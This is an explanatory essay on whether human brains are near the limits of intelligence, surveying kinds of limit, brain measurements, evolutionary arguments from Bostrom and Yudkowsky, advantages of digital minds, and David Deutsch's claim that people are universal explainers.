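# Are Human Brains Near the Limits of Intelligence?

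## What a limit of intelligence could mean

The limits of intelligence are the bounds, if any exist, on how well a mind can learn, reason and act. Humans are by most measures the most intelligent animals on Earth, but it is an open question whether they are near the limit of what is possible or are only the most intelligent to have evolved so far. Neuroscientists ask this about brains, and philosophers and computer scientists ask it about minds of any kind.

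Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) depend heavily on whether people are near the limit of intelligence. If they are, a machine that matches them can improve only a little further, but if the limit is much higher, machines could go far beyond human level. The mathematician I. J. Good assumed in 1965 that the limit is much higher. He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it would build a better successor, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes Good alongside the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a machine that matches a human being, later matches all of humanity combined, and then keeps improving. Both scenarios are possible only if intelligence can rise well above the human level. Technically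 Exists (2018), a personal blog, similarly argues that brain-machine interfaces and genetic enhancement have more to offer the further people are from the maximum.

### Four kinds of limit

People in this debate use "limit" for at least four different things, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

A *limit of reach* is a bound on what a mind could ever understand or compute, given unlimited time and memory. A four-function pocket calculator has a low limit of reach and can never sort a list of names, no matter how much time it has. A laptop can sort the list because it is a *universal computer*, a machine that can run any program given enough time and memory. A patient person with a pencil and enough paper can also work through the steps of any program by hand. The claim that human reach has no limit starts from this fact.

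A *limit of learning* is the most skill any learner could gain from a given body of experience. Suppose a stranger's coin lands heads seven times in ten tosses. A fair coin lands heads at least seven times in about one of every six sets of ten tosses, so this result cannot settle whether the stranger's coin is biased. Without more tosses, a genius could judge the coin no better than anyone else who knows the odds.

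A *physical limit* is a bound that physics sets on the speed, size or energy use of computation. Callers on a high-orbit satellite phone wait about half a second for a reply because the signal cannot travel faster than light, and better electronics will not remove that delay.

A *limit of payoff* is the point beyond which better thinking no longer improves results. In noughts and crosses, for example, two careful players always draw, so a chess grandmaster can do no better than draw against a careful child.

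A mind can be at one of these limits and far from the others. The child is at the limit of payoff in noughts and crosses but far from any limit of learning. The laptop has enormous reach, but without a good program it learns nothing from coin tosses or anything else. An AI that learned exactly as much from its experience as a person does, and could learn no more from it, might still think a thousand times faster, because the limit of learning depends on what the evidence supports, not on how fast a mind thinks.

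The brain may be near a physical limit on energy efficiency without being near a limit of intelligence. In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* (2026), Jinxuan Ma and Wanlin Guo compared the brain's energy use with the *Landauer limit*, the minimum energy that erasing one bit must release as heat at a given temperature. In their model, the limit for a whole human brain is about 2.37 watts. They estimate that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication, which would make it 79% efficient, compared with around a ten-millionth of one percent for the best current chips. The 79% figure is uncertain because Ma and Guo call their limit a rough reference and base it on the maximum estimate from their model. A smaller estimate would lower both the limit and the percentage. Even if they are right that the brain erases bits using almost as little energy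 as physics allows, it could still be using a poor method for learning chess or reading a contract.

### What the words measure

In this debate, "intelligence" can mean either skill at many tasks or efficiency at acquiring new skills. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use a version of the first sense. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general as the range of goals and environments widens. The AI researcher François Chollet gave the second sense a formal measure. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that he complained in 2019 that his field kept switching between the two senses. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallized intelligence (existing knowledge and skills) and fluid intelligence (flexible reasoning about new problems).

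Whether a machine surpasses human intelligence depends on which sense of intelligence is meant. A chess program can be too skilled for any human to beat and still be a rather slow learner, having needed far more practice games than a person could play in a lifetime.

The program lacks *sample efficiency*, the ability to reach a given level of skill from little data or experience. Comparisons of sample efficiency can easily mislead, because no learner starts from nothing. A seventeen-year-old may learn to drive in dozens of hours, but she arrives with years of practice at seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do, and with a nervous system already shaped by evolution. These are part of her *prior*, which is whatever a learner assumes before it sees the data, whether from evolution, earlier learning or design. A comparison that counts only her hours of driving ignores this prior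 and overstates how efficiently she learns.

*Computational efficiency* is how little computation a system needs to reach a given level of performance. Computation is usually measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. The supercomputer Frontier performs about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s and draws 21 million watts, according to *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*. The same article says that measuring a nervous system in this unit is "at least not trivial" and may be a mismeasurement, which is one reason estimates for the brain differ so much. Writers count differences this large in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten, so a thousandfold difference is three orders of magnitude.

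### Whether there is one scale at all

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think that intelligence is not a single quantity like height, though talk of a ceiling suggests it is. They reject what they call the linear model, which places every mind on one line, from narrow AI at the bottom through human-level AI to superintelligence.

They object first that "human level" is a poor landmark because it shifts. Mastery of chess counted as a pinnacle of human intellect until machines achieved it, and then people decided that it had never been enough. The term is also vague. If someone listed every type of mental task and combined the scores into one number, the result would depend on the weight given to each task. One set of weights might give a system a score of 3.56, and another set, just as plausible, would give it a very different score. Human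 beings are also an odd yardstick. They learn language easily but struggle with abstract logic, hold very little in working memory, read and calculate slowly, and cannot do two demanding things at once.

Their deeper objection is that intelligence may not be a single thing that the line could measure. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it has no obvious connection to solving verbal puzzles. They point out that a definition of intelligence without vision would omit a large part of most people's cognition.

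Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", superhuman in some areas and subhuman in others, and sometimes both within one area. Their main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can make it mislabel a picture completely by altering the picture in ways that no person would notice. On the linear model, one such mistake, such as labeling a strawberry a toy poodle, would put the program far below us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider it a blind spot, and compare it to the optical illusions that fool people, which no one takes as evidence that people lack general intelligence.

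The case against measuring intelligence with a single number is strong, though it is weaker where it relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that human abilities are largely separate. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. But the argument doesn't depend on Gardner's view, because a correlation among humans, who all share one basic brain design, gives little reason to expect the same correlation in machines of a different design.

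If intelligence has no single scale, it has no single limit. We then have to ask separately how near people are to the best possible performance at arithmetic, at proving theorems, or at learning a language from what they hear. Some of these questions are easy to answer. Nobody can work out a hundred digits of pi in their head, and a cheap computer can do it in an instant. People and machines can still be compared, as long as the comparison is made one ability at a time. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how alien the workings of language models might be, makes a compatible point about earlier work on machine intelligence, that an AI can be radically unlike a person and still be comparable with one in reasoning, planning, learning or scientific ability.

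"Far above human" can have a definite meaning if it is stated as a ratio, for a particular ability and in a particular unit. A system that learned a language as well as a child does, from a hundredth of the words, would be 100 times as sample-efficient at that task. Such ratios are possible for data, time and energy because these are measured in units, but not for most test scores. Someone who scores 90 on a test is not necessarily twice as intelligent as someone who scores 45.

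A machine that beats people at every ability on the list comes out ahead overall, whatever weights the abilities are given. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen, and expect people to keep some advantages for as long as their architecture differs from that of machines. Bostrom defined superintelligence as greatly exceeding human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", so anyone who forecasts it in his sense disagrees with them. Much of the forecasting question does not depend on who is right. A machine far ahead of people at research and planning, but worse than a toddler at picking up toys, would already have passed them in the abilities that Good's argument depends on.

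### The brain in figures

Arguments about how close the brain is to some limit rely on a handful of measurements, a few of which are less reliable than their fame suggests.

The best-known figure is the count of 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. The 95% confidence interval for the average in that study was 73 to 99 billion. A later study used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found an average of about 67 billion, with a range of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely found no clear explanation for the gap and concluded that nobody knows the number. This uncertainty matters little in a debate about orders of magnitude, since 61 and 99 billion are within a factor of two.

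Synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal to one another, are harder to count. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) collects estimates ranging from 1,000 to 30,000 synapses per neuron. A standard textbook gives about 100 trillion for the whole brain, but another source gives 150 trillion for the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, alone. Nowinski multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and halves the result, because each synapse joins two neurons. With 86 billion neurons, this gives between 43 trillion and 1.3 quadrillion synapses.

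The brain uses about 20 watts of power. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* derives this figure from a daily requirement of roughly 400 kilocalories, and Wang (2026), in *How does the brain do more with less energy?*, uses the same figure, though *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives 12 watts. At 20 watts, the brain takes around 20% of the body's energy while making up about 2% of its weight. In newborns, the brain's share of resting energy is 65%, according to *The Limits of Intelligence*, a 2011 Scientific American article. The brain uses most of its energy whether or not it is working on a task. *The restless brain*, a review of the brain's background activity, reports that a mental task often adds less than 5% to the baseline.

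Signals in the human brain travel at about the pace of a runner. Van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues measured their speed in *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* (2023), using electrodes on the brains of 74 epilepsy patients aged 4 to 51. They sent a small electrical pulse into one spot and timed the response at another. In adults, signals travelled at 3 to 6 metres per second on long-range connections, about twice the speed in children, and at 2 to 3 metres per second on short connections between neighbouring folds. These speeds are averages over many fibres. In *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied 17 people and found a few fast connections among a majority of slow ones. The speed of the fastest connections is partly guesswork. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical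 white matter* reports human nerve fibres up to 9 thousandths of a millimetre thick, which might carry signals at 30 metres per second.

### Who holds which view

Technically Exists argues that the limit is far above human intelligence, because it would be a strange coincidence if the least intelligence that can build a civilization were also the most that physics permits. Good and Bostrom both assumed that machines could become much more intelligent than people.

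People who say humans are near the limit of intelligence have different limits in mind. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman wrote in a review that "we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence", a claim about brains made of neurons and not about machines. Mind Matters (2022), an online magazine, quotes him to argue that attempts to engineer superintelligent humans genetically will fail. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the thinnest fibres in the cortex are close to a physical limit, but he expects diminishing returns for the brain as a whole rather than a hard stop. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* goes further in its title, and describes high intelligence as the product of a one-in-a-billion evolutionary event. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* argues that a superintelligence on present-day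 chips would need more energy than civilization has, but does not claim that one is impossible in principle.

Other objections have little to do with neurons or energy use. The physicist David Deutsch holds that people can already understand anything that can be understood. Some researchers think that human learning is already close to the best that any learner could do with the same experience. Others doubt that a machine could achieve much more, however intelligent it was.

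## The case that evolution stopped short of any ceiling

People who think the limit of intelligence is far above us usually start from how human intelligence came about. Put together from several writers, their argument runs like this:

1. Natural selection rewards reproduction. It favours better thinking only where better thinking leads to more surviving offspring.
2. Selection works by small changes to parts that already exist, and it cannot plan ahead.
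3. Human-level cognition appeared very recently in evolutionary time.
4. A technological civilization began about as soon as some species was intelligent enough to start one.
5. So people have the intelligence they have because evolution had got that far when civilization began, and not because it had reached a maximum.

The blogger Kaura argues in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that the skills that helped our ancestors have children are not quite the skills that large-scale technology demands. Our ancestors lived in groups, where a likeable person could rely on other people's cleverness, so charm was sometimes more useful for having children than good reasoning.

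In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) uses the wheel to illustrate evolution's lack of foresight. A freely turning wheel is very efficient, and our cells contain one in a molecule called ATP synthase. Yet evolution has produced very few others because useful intermediate stages are rare, whereas an engineer can picture the finished wheel and work backwards from it.

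Whether evolution has had time to improve us since civilization began depends on how fast genes spread. Yudkowsky uses the standard result that a new mutation that raises its carriers' fitness by a fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading through a whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. A mutation worth 3% in a population of 500,000 has a 6% chance and needs about 875 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 22,000 years, almost twice as long as anyone has farmed. Selection can work faster on genes that are already common, and Yudkowsky cites a claim that human genetic change has sped up as much as a hundredfold since farming began. Even so, evolution has had little time since then to build new mental machinery.

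The claim that civilization began "as soon as" it could is true only on an evolutionary timescale. Our species existed for about 300,000 years before it took up farming, but that is short compared with the roughly six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

### The threshold argument

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that we are probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted in Goodreads, *Superintelligence Quotes*). He added that we filled that niche because we got there first, not because we are optimally adapted to it. If intelligence rose gradually over millions of years, the first species to reach the necessary level would have only just passed it when civilization began, and evolution has been too slow to add much since.

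This assumes that intelligence was the last thing missing. Bostrom, in his 2009 essay *Superintelligence* (not the later book of the same title), called brain power arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization". But our ancestors may have lacked something else, such as a stable climate or enough people in one place. If so, they could have been intelligent enough for farming and cities long before they had either, and we could be well above the minimum intelligence needed for them.

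Even if Bostrom is right that we are close to the minimum, we could also be close to the maximum. A trained cyclist has barely enough power to keep a pedal-powered aircraft in the air, and is also near the limit of what human legs can produce. The same might be true of minds. If they became almost impossible to improve just above our level, we would still have evolved when we did, and the fossils and the first cities would look the same.

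So the argument also needs the premise that improving a mind does not become drastically harder just above the human level. Bostrom's sentence doesn't support this premise, but Yudkowsky argues for it. He writes that there is no known reason for the difficulty of building intelligence to rise sharply just after the human level, and he considers such a specific irregularity improbable without evidence. Technically Exists relied on the same idea in its argument from coincidence.

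If the maximum could be anywhere in a wide range, it is unlikely to fall in the narrow band just above us. This argument would lose its force if something linked the maximum to the minimum. For brains made of neurons, the two could conceivably share a cause, since the drawbacks that made human intelligence so slow to evolve might also stop it from going much further. For machines, it is hard to see what would link them.

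*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020), a paper on the moral claims AI systems might have, starts from the idea that biological minds "occupy a small corner of a much larger space of possible minds". That is very likely true, but a larger space need not contain better minds, just as most of the countless ways to fold a paper plane produce one that flies worse than the usual design.

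### What the hominid record adds

The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted by Kaura, asked what evidence we have that humans are not the limit of intelligence. Yudkowsky looks for evidence in the history of the hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. He argues that progress should have slowed if each improvement had been much harder than the last. It took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained ape that walked upright, to *Homo erectus*, but only about 1.8 million more to reach *Homo sapiens*. He admits that these species are arbitrary markers and may not be equal steps in intelligence, but he thinks that tools, campfires, throat shapes and brain sizes all point to steady or slightly accelerating progress.

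He also argues from the growth of hominid brains that extra thinking was worth more than other uses of the same energy, at least for most of the time those brains were growing. The brain uses a fifth of the body's energy, which could go to the immune system instead. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19% of the body's energy, and more thinking were worth little, the brain should shrink and leave the saved energy for other uses. Instead, hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's.

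Progress could have stayed steady even as further gains became more difficult, if selection for intelligence became much stronger along the way. Yudkowsky thinks selection almost certainly did become stronger, but the mutation formula limits how much this can explain. If the advantage of a typical mutation had fallen from 3% to 0.03%, evolution would have nearly stopped. The mutation's chance of spreading would have fallen to 0.06%, and it would have needed about 87,500 generations, or more than two million years, to spread.

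But the formula measures success in leaving offspring, not in thinking. Where people compete for mates, someone only slightly cleverer than a rival may win outright, so a tiny mental gain can bring a large gain in fitness. Yudkowsky accepts that this would weaken his case to some degree. He also accepts that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in very recent times, since Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours, and that the returns on more thinking may have levelled off sharply.

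This concession weakens the case, because the most recent part of the record should be the best guide to what lies just above us. It does not defeat the case, since better thinking may have stopped leading to more children. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's usual example of extreme human intelligence, had only one child.

Luck could also hide how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, because nobody is there to notice on planets where it never did. Yudkowsky summarizes a 2012 analysis of this problem by Carl Shulman and Bostrom. If many lockpickers each have five hours to open five locks, and each lock usually takes ten hours or a hundred, very few will succeed. Those who do will have spent about as long, on average, on a ten-hour lock as on a hundred-hour one. Very improbable steps in evolution should likewise be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history. One is therefore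 unlikely to have occurred in the few million years between *Australopithecus* and us, so the last part of the route to human intelligence probably didn't depend on extreme luck. But this reasoning applies only to the steps that led to us, because we would be here whether or not the next step was nearly impossible.

Another reason for doubt is that humans have achieved more than chimpanzees, such as reaching the Moon, partly because there are billions of us and we use language to pass on what we learn. A species can begin to accumulate knowledge only once. If that change explains most of our lead over chimpanzees, we can infer little from that lead about what a still better brain would achieve.

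Yudkowsky replies that a species as young as ours is unlikely to have gained 99% of the possible benefit of sharing knowledge. People pass on skills through speech and years of schooling, while software could copy them directly. He also raises the best objection to his own argument, which is that going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter more than all later improvements in sharing, and the fossil record can't settle whether it does.

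Human abilities and limits are better evidence than fossils because they require less extrapolation. Most of us cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads. Yudkowsky points out that by 2013 the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was far better than former world champion Garry Kasparov while running on 2.8 billion operations per second, which a cheap computer could manage. Von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than an average person's, yet he did far more in science, so the ordinary human brain is not at the limit even of its own basic design. These cases prove that arithmetic and chess can be done better than humans do them, and mathematics better than most humans do it. It is reasonable to infer from them that there is as much room for improvement in research or planning.

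### Trade-offs in brains and machines

Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel suspect that human abilities are already well balanced against one another, and that a machine would face the same trade-offs. According to Kaura, Hoel compares mental abilities to linked sliders, where paying closer attention might mean remembering less. He points to savants, people with an extraordinary ability in one area and serious difficulties in others. If every gain in one ability means a loss in another, a mind much better than ours at everything may be impossible.

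Kaura replies that many of the brain's trade-offs are for things a machine does not need. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and a brain has to run on food, keep its cells alive, and handle a lot of social life unrelated to science or engineering. A machine could drop all of these requirements and use the freed resources for thinking.

Where a real conflict between abilities remains, a machine might be able to change its settings to suit the task, whereas a person who would be more creative with a worse memory cannot temporarily weaken it.

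Kaura also argues that mental abilities tend to rise and fall together among people, whereas Hoel's sliders would lead us to expect the opposite. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because good childhood nutrition could improve every ability at once even if the abilities still competed for the same energy. The point about unneeded functions is much stronger, and it fits the history of engineering. According to the website Fourmilab's review of Bostrom's book, biology never produced a locomotive or an airliner, and machines quickly went far beyond their biological predecessors. An airliner can carry hundreds of people across an ocean partly because it doesn't have to reproduce or repair itself.

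Machines will have trade-offs of their own, as Kaura concedes, and we cannot locate them by studying brains. The brain's compromises are therefore poor evidence that machines must stop near our level, and they do not show how intelligent machines could become.

### What needs a better algorithm, and what needs only more hardware

A machine could surpass people without thinking in a better way than they do. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does, but much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on tasks they can divide. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals cannot. Pablo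 and Leo add in *Quality superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry, that a quality superintelligence must also be at least as fast as a typical human mind.

Once a program can match a person, speeding it up requires only faster hardware, and building a collective requires only more copies and some way to organize them. Improving the quality of its thinking requires a better algorithm, though more hardware may help. Quality is also the hardest of the three to define. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom never properly discusses what intelligence is and moves between three different conceptions of it.

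*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives a longer list of advantages, covering both AI programs and "uploads", hypothetical copies of human minds that run as software. The table sorts these advantages by what each one mainly requires.

| Advantage | Main requirement | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Faster thought | Faster hardware | A mind that runs 10% faster gains more than a month of thinking each year |
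| More parallel power and memory | More hardware, and a mind that can use it | Weighing more considerations at once |
| Copying | More hardware | A trained worker without two or three decades of upbringing |
| Improved algorithms | Better algorithm | The same work in less time or memory |
| New mental modules | Better algorithm | A sense for computer code that works as vision does for objects |
| Editable motivation | Changes to the mind, or fresh copies | Work without boredom or fatigue |
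| Perfect co-operation | Copies that share the same goals | Groups without free riders |
| Better communication and shared skills | Changes to the mind, fewer between near-identical copies | One mind learns a skill and passes it to the rest |
| Fewer biases | Better algorithm, sometimes more hardware | More reliable judgement |

Copying a digital mind can sometimes bring the same benefit as improving its design. Sotala takes one example from Shulman, who suggested in 2010 that an upload could save a copy of itself while it was rested and motivated. When the working copy grew tired, the saved one could replace it, and nobody would need to understand how fatigue works in the brain.

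Adding hardware does not always increase speed proportionally. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, under which *n* processors speed up a task by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) if a fraction *f* of it can run in parallel. If 95% of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it slightly less than 20 times as fast, and even a million cannot make it more than 20 times as fast. Extra processors can, however, let a mind take on a larger problem in the same time.

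In 1999 Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people, about 5,000 of whom voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best individual members, but Kasparov still won. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that human groups combine their intelligence badly, because no player could copy a skill or a line of thought directly to the others. He later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, and said that this weakened the evidence substantially. Even without that complication, the game would show only how well people pool their thinking, and copies of one program might do it much better.

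The room for better algorithms is less certain. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark on which performance improved by a factor of about 43 million between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. Programs can clearly remain very inefficient for years, but we can't infer from this how inefficient the brain's methods are. Sotala also allows that general intelligence may be a collection of special tricks with no compact theory behind it, in which case improving a mind could be slow and difficult.

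The missing premise in the threshold argument therefore matters much less for a machine's advantages in speed and number of copies than for any advantage in how it learns and reasons. Even if the brain already used the best possible method of learning and reasoning, a machine that ran the same method much faster, or in a million copies, would outperform any person at work that depends on speed or can be divided among many minds.

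Bostrom also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, since fast minds or large groups of minds could do the research needed to design better ones. This requires that better designs exist and that research can find them. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom does not claim to know how intelligent a mind could be, but he is confident that machines could be much more intelligent than anything biological.

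## The case that human minds can already understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing at Oxford, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that can be understood. He thinks an AI could exceed us only in speed and memory, and that people could add both to themselves. His view rules out Bostrom's quality superintelligence, which could do intellectual work that people cannot.

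### Deutsch's argument

The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply. Deutsch argues that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply more of it, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no amount of speed or memory could supply, then Rees is claiming that part of the world has no explanation. Deutsch considers this an appeal to the supernatural, and writes that anyone who accepts a realm that only superhumans can explain had no reason to give up the Greek myths.

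In the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Deutsch why AIs would not be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch's answer covers both hardware and software. On hardware, he says that the brain is *Turing-complete*, meaning that it is a universal computer, so its only limits are speed and memory. He adds that if a computer can think faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

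On software, Deutsch considers whether some concepts are inherently incomprehensible to us. He thinks a device could give a person an ability their brain lacked, whether mathematical insight or the capacity to love. Even if an alien had a special part of its brain for ideas that we cannot have, that part would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that computed the right signals and released the right chemicals could do the same job.

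He calls people *universal explainers*, able to create an explanation of anything that has one. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he thinks they do this by guessing at explanations and then criticising their guesses. He also thinks the ability appeared in a single "jump to universality", a change that turns a system with a narrow range into one with an unlimited range. For example, a script with one picture per word can record only the words that have pictures, but once it has signs for sounds, it can record any word, including words nobody has coined yet.

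In an essay carried by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch argues that AI researchers may be missing only a single idea. People can create explanations and apes cannot, so he reasons that the instructions for doing it must lie in the few differences between human and chimpanzee DNA. He told Patel that he would expect even an ape's brain to be able to run a human mind if someone could rewire it neuron by neuron. In his view, a machine that could create explanations would be a person, with the same range as any other person.

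### Whether an explainer can be partly universal

If explanatory ability came in levels, people might be at a low level, with better explainers above them. Deutsch therefore needs a reason to think that explanatory ability does not come in levels.

Patel suggested that cats already have a little of the ability to explain. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a worktop, jump at the handle and open it, which looks like forming a theory and testing it. Deutsch thinks animals do not explain anything at all. He replied that the cat's genes contain a very sophisticated program for moving through unfamiliar places, which would make another cat do the same thing in the same situation. He added that a dog stuck in a bush shakes itself until it gets free because it has no concept of making things briefly worse in order to escape.

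He also rejects any limit on understanding that has no explanation. Mathematicians have proved that some questions are undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer them, and he accepts these limits because the proofs show why they exist. He says that even an undecidable function in the laws of physics would not stop us from understanding those laws, because we could name the function and study its properties, even if we could not always calculate its value.

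This is a good reason not to assume a barrier, but it does not show that there is none. Rees can say that some minds could explain a part of the world that ours cannot, without saying that no mind could. Deutsch admitted to Patel that no experiment could refute his theory that all interesting problems are solvable.

Some systems in computer science also fall between the narrow and the universal. A simple machine that keeps its notes in one pile, and can read only the top note, can check whether the brackets in a formula match, but it cannot run every program. With a second pile, it becomes universal. That fits Deutsch's idea that a small change can produce a jump, but the machine with one pile is still an intermediate level. Explanation might have such levels too. Deutsch himself calls them "conceivable" and only tentatively assumes that there are none. He also proposes in the book that someone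 who cannot program a mental ability has not understood it. Nobody can yet program a universal explainer to his satisfaction, so by his own test nobody understands explanation well enough to rule out a partial explainer.

### Two kinds of universality

Deutsch claims more than that brains are Turing-complete, but critics often treat the two claims as the same. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) accuses him of confusing theoretical universality with actual performance, as though all Turing-complete computers were equally capable. Turing-completeness is about which programs a machine can run, while explanatory universality is about what one particular kind of program can do, so a phone can have the first without the second. Deutsch's 2012 essay relies on this difference when it says that ordinary computers could run a mind but that nobody knows how to program one.

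The distinction is also a problem for Deutsch, because proving that a brain can carry out every computation would not prove that its owner can understand every explanation. A commenter in the online discussion gives the example of the Ackermann function, which has a short definition but grows so fast that its value for the inputs 5 and 5 is far too large to write out. With unlimited time and paper, he could calculate it by following the rules, but he doubts that this would help him understand the result. People can also understand things they have never computed.

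The difference also matters for current AI. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses Deutsch's idea to argue that language models are not on the way to becoming persons, because they recombine their training data and do not create new explanations. This could be true even though they run on universal computers. But the argument needs a way to tell new explanations from recombinations of old ones, and people also build their theories largely from ideas they have learned.

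### Memory, mental structure and time

The most common objection to Deutsch is that a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain has. One of his defenders in the discussion replies that people can make more memory whenever they need it. This answers the simplest form of the objection, because we call a laptop universal even though its memory is also finite.

It works less well for understanding. A library lets a person look up more, but it doesn't let them hold more ideas in mind at once, and some explanations may make sense only when someone can consider enough of the parts together. Another commenter compares a person relying on written steps to the man in the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook and understands none of them. Even if the person and notebook together understand something, the person alone may not.

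A second objection is that we cannot wipe our brains and start again. We may be stuck with inborn ways of organizing language or experience, and a mind with a blind spot might never notice it. Deutsch again answers that a device could add whatever was missing. Physics gives him some support, since nobody can picture four-dimensional spacetime, yet physicists have learned to reason about it accurately. So people can get past some of their inborn limits, though this doesn't show that they will get past all of them.

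Deutsch largely accepts the objection that life is too short. He told Patel that two people can have only so many conversations before they die, and that some versions of the travelling salesman problem would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. The problem is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With 30 cities there are about 4.4 × 10^30 possible round trips, and a computer that checked a billion every second would need about ten thousand times the age of the universe. Cleverer methods can find the best route through thousands of cities, so a better method can help far more than a faster computer. Deutsch would count the method as knowledge, which people can learn.

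Patel's hardest questions were about differences between people. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults could not do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those adults could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, except for people with serious brain defects. He thinks the others lack knowledge and the wish to acquire it, like a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn.

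Patel replied that identical twins raised in different families have very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unidentified trait the twins share might affect how adults treat them, and therefore their scores. That is possible, but it is odd for Deutsch to appeal to an unidentified trait when he rejects limits on understanding because nobody has explained them. However, the twin results do not refute his main claim, because two people could differ greatly in how easily they learn and still be able to learn the same things eventually.

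### LeCun against Hassabis

Two leading AI researchers had a similar argument in public in December 2025. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks human intelligence is highly specialized and our feeling of being general is "simply an illusion". He said people are terrible at chess, for example, because they lack the speed and memory to explore enough possible moves.

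Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, citing the "no free lunch" theorem. But he argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and AI foundation models (large models trained on broad data) are "approximate Turing Machines". He admitted that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen does not play perfectly, but found it more impressive that people had invented chess, science and the 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

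Elon Musk sided with Hassabis. According to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*, LeCun then said the disagreement was largely about words. He conceded that the brain is Turing-complete in theory, but said it is extremely inefficient at most computational problems and can represent only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible functions.

A rough calculation supports the last point. In an earlier interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, LeCun noted that the optic nerve has about a million fibres and treated its signal as a million bits. That allows 2^1,000,000 different images, or about 10^301,030. A yes-or-no visual task, such as deciding whether a picture contains a cat, gives one answer for every image, so there are 2^(10^301,030) possible tasks. Suppose that a brain has 100 trillion synapses and that each stores 32 bits, which is generous.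 The brain then holds 3.2 × 10^15 bits and can be set up in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) ways. Even if each arrangement performed a different task, the brain could not be set up to perform almost any of the possible tasks.

The same is true of any machine that anyone could build. Writing down the answers for a typical task would take about 10^301,030 bits, and the observable universe has only around 10^80 atoms. Nearly all of these tasks are random lists of answers with no pattern to learn. The calculation shows that no finite mind can do everything, but it doesn't show whether people are near the best that a finite mind can do.

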